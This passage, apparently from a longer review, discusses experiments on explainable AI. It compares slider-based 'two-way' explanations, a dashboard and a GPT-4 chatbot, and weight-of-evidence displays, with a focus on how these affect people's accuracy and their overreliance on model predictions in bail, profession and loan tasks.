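Everyone practised on a few cases and then judged 20 more. One group had no help at any point. Two groups practised with one-way explanations, then one judged the 20 cases with one-way explanations and the other with no help. The other three groups practised with two-way explanations, then one judged the 20 cases with two-way explanations, one with one-way explanations and one with no help.

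Half of the 20 cases were of a kind the model hadn't been trained on. In the release task, for example, Liu and colleagues trained the model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then also tested it on younger ones. They expected people to notice when the model applied a pattern to cases it didn't fit. The table shows how often people were right without help and how often the model was right on its own.

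| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, all six groups were less accurate than the model in every task. The model did worse on unfamiliar defendants, which is partly why people came closer to its accuracy there and sometimes slightly exceeded it, though never significantly.

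Two-way explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over one-way ones in any task. In the two defendant tasks, no group differed significantly from any other, including the group that worked without the model's predictions. In the profession task, people were more accurate when they had help on screen, but the kind of help made no significant difference.

The results for overreliance were similar. In the release task, the group with two-way explanations throughout agreed with more of the model's wrong predictions than any other group, although the difference from the group with one-way explanations throughout was not significant. On familiar defendants, that two-way group agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than with right ones.

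This null result is much stronger evidence than one from a small study, because with 216 people in each group, the experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a small overall difference. But it tested only one kind of interaction, on simple linear models. In these models, a given value of an input added or subtracted the same amount for everyone, so the colours already showed much of what a slider could reveal. Sliders may be more useful when the effect of one input depends on another.

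### Did probing reinforce what people already believed?

In both defendant tasks, people who had two-way explanations on screen while judging were significantly more likely to call the help useful than those with one-way explanations. In the profession task there was no significant difference.

At the end of the defendant tasks, Liu and colleagues asked people which three inputs had most influenced their own predictions. In the release task, people who had used two-way explanations named age and type of offence more often, and previous convictions less often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that probing may reinforce existing biases. Someone who already believes that young people reoffend might try the age slider, see the prediction change and take that as confirmation.

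A pilot study with 15 students gives this idea some support. The students thought aloud as they worked, and they tended to reject the model's predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuitions. One student, who considered drug offences minor, overruled the model because it linked them to breaking release terms. But students did this with explanations in general, so the study doesn't show that sliders made the problem worse.

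The main experiment can't show whether participants were confirming a prejudice they already had, because nobody asked them what they believed beforehand. They may have named race because they had learned something true about the data. In the reoffending task, race was among the three inputs most strongly correlated with the outcome, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this might partly justify naming it. It would still be troubling if a tool encouraged people to judge defendants by race, but that would be a different problem.

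Their interpretation fits the release task better. In that task, previous convictions were among the three strongest predictors and age was not, so people's attention did shift towards a weaker predictor. Even so, their accuracy did not fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also suspected that people with two-way explanations on screen made more mistakes when they overruled the model. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it was not significant.

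The comparison is slightly uneven because half of the people in the one-way groups had help on screen while they judged the 20 cases, compared with two thirds in the two-way groups. That could explain some of the difference in the inputs they named. In a better test, researchers would ask people which inputs they expect to matter, then let some of them use the sliders and check whether their original expectations became stronger.

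### A dashboard, preset questions and a chatbot

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided first, then saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. The model was right about seven of the ten.

One group saw only the prediction. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs. A third got the same explanations by choosing preset questions in a chat window. A fourth had this chat with added prompts that compared the reasons for the model's prediction with the three inputs each person had named as most important. The last group got the explanations from a chatbot based on GPT-4 and could type anything.

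The dashboard allowed what-if queries, so the experiment had no group with one-way explanations.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Preset questions | Preset questions with prompts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Right predictions followed | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

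The two middle rows are calculated from the reported accuracy and agreement, using the formula for joint accuracy, and could be off by a point or two because of rounding. They show that accuracy barely changed because, with every kind of explanation, people followed more of the model's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. The differences in accuracy were not quite significant (p = .059), and every group was less accurate than the model alone.

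Chatbot users were the worst at resisting the model's mistakes. When they started with the right answer and the model disagreed, they kept their answer 11% of the time, compared with 23% for users with preset questions, 29% for dashboard users and 57% for users who saw only the prediction. The chatbot result differed significantly from the dashboard result, but the preset-question result did not.

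The chatbot result is tentative because the measure depends on at most three applicants per participant, the only ones the model got wrong. The researchers also added the chatbot group in a follow-up, so participants were not randomly assigned to the chatbot or the other systems. Those recruited later may have differed in other ways.

### What people understood and how much they trusted the model

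Gaole He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation can lead to better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. In the introduction they call the improvements limited, which is closer to the results. Aishwarya (2023), in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, reports average ratings out of 5 for the four groups that took part before the chatbot was added.

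| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Preset questions | Preset questions with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations improved my understanding of which inputs matter | Not asked | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| I understand why the system gave these explanations | Not asked | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| The system is understandable and predictable | 3.18 | 3.67 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| I trust the system | 2.87 | 3.40 | 3.41 | 3.38 |

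The dashboard and the two chats did not differ significantly, though the dashboard scored highest on the second question. People who were given explanations did rate the system as more predictable than people who saw only the prediction.

As an objective measure, the researchers also asked participants after each decision to name the three inputs that had influenced them most, then scored how closely these matched the model's importance ranking. The average score was 0.79 out of 1 for people who saw only the prediction, and 0.88 for people with the dashboard or either set of preset questions. Chatbot users scored significantly lower than the dashboard group and both preset-question groups.

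This measure has little to do with how well people understood the model. Everyone who had explanations could see the importance ranking, so people could score well by copying it. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly, because she would name different reasons for her own decision.

People's first answers are more informative because they gave them before seeing the prediction for that applicant. Aishwarya found that in these answers, people with preset questions agreed with the model significantly more often than people who had only seen predictions, but the dashboard group did not. So some of what people learned from the chats seems to have carried over to new applicants. But the groups with explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so this doesn't show that people learned more from a chat than from a dashboard.

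### Why the chatbot's users followed so many errors

Gaole He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth. On their account, explanations made people feel they understood the system and therefore trust it too much, and the chatbot's fluent answers strengthened the illusion.

Their evidence for the illusion is a correlation. Among people who saw explanations, those who felt they understood the inputs better were less likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong (−0.29). Chromik and colleagues measured the illusion by having people rate their understanding before and after a test.

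But the objective measure had a nearly identical correlation with keeping a right answer (−0.30). If people followed errors because they overestimated their understanding, feeling knowledgeable should have predicted overreliance better than matching the model's reasons did. A simpler explanation is that people who accepted the model's reasons also accepted its answers.

The trust ratings also don't fit well with the idea that fluent dialogue could raise trust faster than understanding. The chatbot's users followed more wrong predictions than people with the dashboard or preset questions, but gave slightly lower trust ratings. The difference in trust was not significant.

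Other differences between the groups could explain the result. Some people asked the chatbot directly whether the applicant was creditworthy. An answer that repeated the model's prediction may have felt like a second opinion, although it added no new evidence. Chatbot users also looked at charts of how an input affects predictions in general about 4 times on average, compared with about 14 for people with preset questions.

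Tiredness may have mattered too. The researchers paid everyone £4 for an estimated 30 minutes, plus 5p for each right decision, but the chatbot's users took just over an hour on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people copied an AI's errors less when the reward for being right was larger, so a 5p bonus may have been too small to keep people thinking carefully by the tenth applicant.

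### The cost in time

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people with two-way explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others. Some of that gap may be because the group without help practised on only two cases instead of five or six.

The difference was larger in the loan experiment, where the chatbot's users took 28 minutes longer than the dashboard's users, or nearly three minutes more per applicant. At that rate, a loan officer who handled 30 applications a day would need almost an hour and a half more. Part of the extra time was probably spent waiting, because the software called the language model 13 times per applicant on average. Faster software would reduce that wait.

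Conversation doesn't always take longer. In a study by Slack and colleagues, healthcare workers were faster with a chat than with a dashboard, but they were looking up particular facts and could stop once they found them. Someone deciding whether to believe a prediction has no such obvious point at which to stop.

Some people avoid this problem by not using the controls at all. In Liu and colleagues' pilot, participants either left the controls alone unless prompted or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues responded by adding a video of someone using the controls and a running count of the cases on which the participant had used them. Another participant used the controls on the first few cases to see where the model's prediction changed, and then felt no need for them. That seems reasonable, so low use isn't always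 a sign of failure.

In the loan experiment, people had to view at least two explanations before they could move on. Few banks would require this of their staff, so people using these systems at work might get less from them and spend less time on them.

### Showing evidence for and against each option

Explainable AI systems usually give an answer and then justify it, a pattern that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The person chooses an option to consider and asks for the evidence for and against it. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence instead of the recommendation.

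Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using a measure called weight of evidence. For each input, it compares how common the person's value is under one option with how common it is under the others:

weight of evidence = ln(probability of this value if the option is true ÷ probability of this value if it is false)

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had missed a payment before they applied, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of ln(3), or 1.10, in favour of default. Suppose also that 20% of defaulters had been in their job for at least six years, compared with 40% of those who repay. Being in a job that long then has a weight of ln(0.5), or −0.69. For an applicant with both, the total is 0.41, so the evidence on balance favours default.

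She will probably still repay. If one applicant in five defaults, the odds of default are 1 to 4, or 0.25, before considering the evidence. Assuming the two inputs are independent, the evidence multiplies those odds by 1.5 (3 × 0.5), which gives 0.375, or a 27% chance of default. An officer who sees only the evidence for and against could easily miss this, so such a display should also show how common each outcome is.

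Le and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using three equally common price bands for houses. Participants saw six facts about each house and judged how likely each band was. The first group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. The third saw the evidence for all three bands, also without the prediction. The third group made more accurate judgements than the other two. It relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but made slightly less use of right ones.

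Participants can sometimes work out a hidden prediction from the evidence. When the options are equally common, the model can predict by choosing the option with the highest total weight, and a participant who adds up the evidence for each option can do the same. The benefit of hiding the prediction may come from making people compare the options before they settle on one.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find the same benefit. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Some had no help, and others saw the model's recommendation, its evidence, or both. The group that tested Miller's design got no recommendation and had to click separate buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were not significantly better, and they made little use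 of the evidence.

Kornowicz scored estimates by the squared difference from the truth, so a participant who gives an 80% chance that someone earns more than the median gets 0.04 if that is true and 0.64 if not. Each participant made four estimates, so one confident mistake changes their score a lot, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. The clicking could also matter, because Le and colleagues showed people evidence from the start.

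The number of options may be another reason for the different results. With three price bands, evidence about the other two gives people information that an explanation of the prediction leaves out, but with only two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Kornowicz's evidence came from the same kind of feature importance scores as our loan applicant's list. The applicant would therefore see her original list without the bank's decision: +2 for years in her job as evidence for approval, and −8 for debt, −6 for the missed payment and −4 for income as evidence against it.

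The loan experiment's preset questions with prompts were also an attempt to apply Miller's idea. They did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with ordinary preset questions. But participants who got the prompts still saw the model's prediction, so the result is little evidence of how a design that leaves out the prediction would perform.

A less drastic option is to withhold only doubtful recommendations. According to Kornowicz, Ma and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when the system showed only the recommendations that were more likely to be right and otherwise gave just the explanation.

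### Practising before the decision

People could also use two-way explanations to learn about a model beforehand, and then make decisions without seeing its predictions. Liu and colleagues tested this with one group. On unfamiliar defendants in the release task, that group's answers matched the model's wrong predictions significantly less often than those of the groups with help on screen.

Practice doesn't explain this, however, because the same was true of the group that never had any help. Neither group could see the prediction for the case they were judging, so they could agree with a model's mistake only by making the same mistake themselves. People who practised with two-way explanations had the best accuracy relative to the model in this task, but the difference was not significant. In the profession task, practice alone was significantly worse than having help on screen for familiar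 biographies, where the model was far more accurate than people.

The practice was also very short. Liu and colleagues had planned ten practice cases but cut them to five or six because people in the pilot found the training too long and difficult. They chose cases to illustrate the most important inputs rather than to show where the model fails.

Training people on examples of a model's failures looks more promising. Gaole He and colleagues report that Chiang and Yin reduced overreliance with a tutorial that revealed an AI system's limitations. Our bank could show new loan officers the five seasonal cannery workers whom its model rejected but who repaid their loans. The officers would then know what to look for in similar applications, and wouldn't need to discover the problem with a slider.

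A bank can do this only for errors it already knows about. For new kinds of applicants, Liu and colleagues suggest telling people how similar a case is to the ones the model learned from. They didn't test this, but their results show why it could help. In the release task, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 55% on younger defendants, and nothing on the screen showed people that the training data included no one that young.
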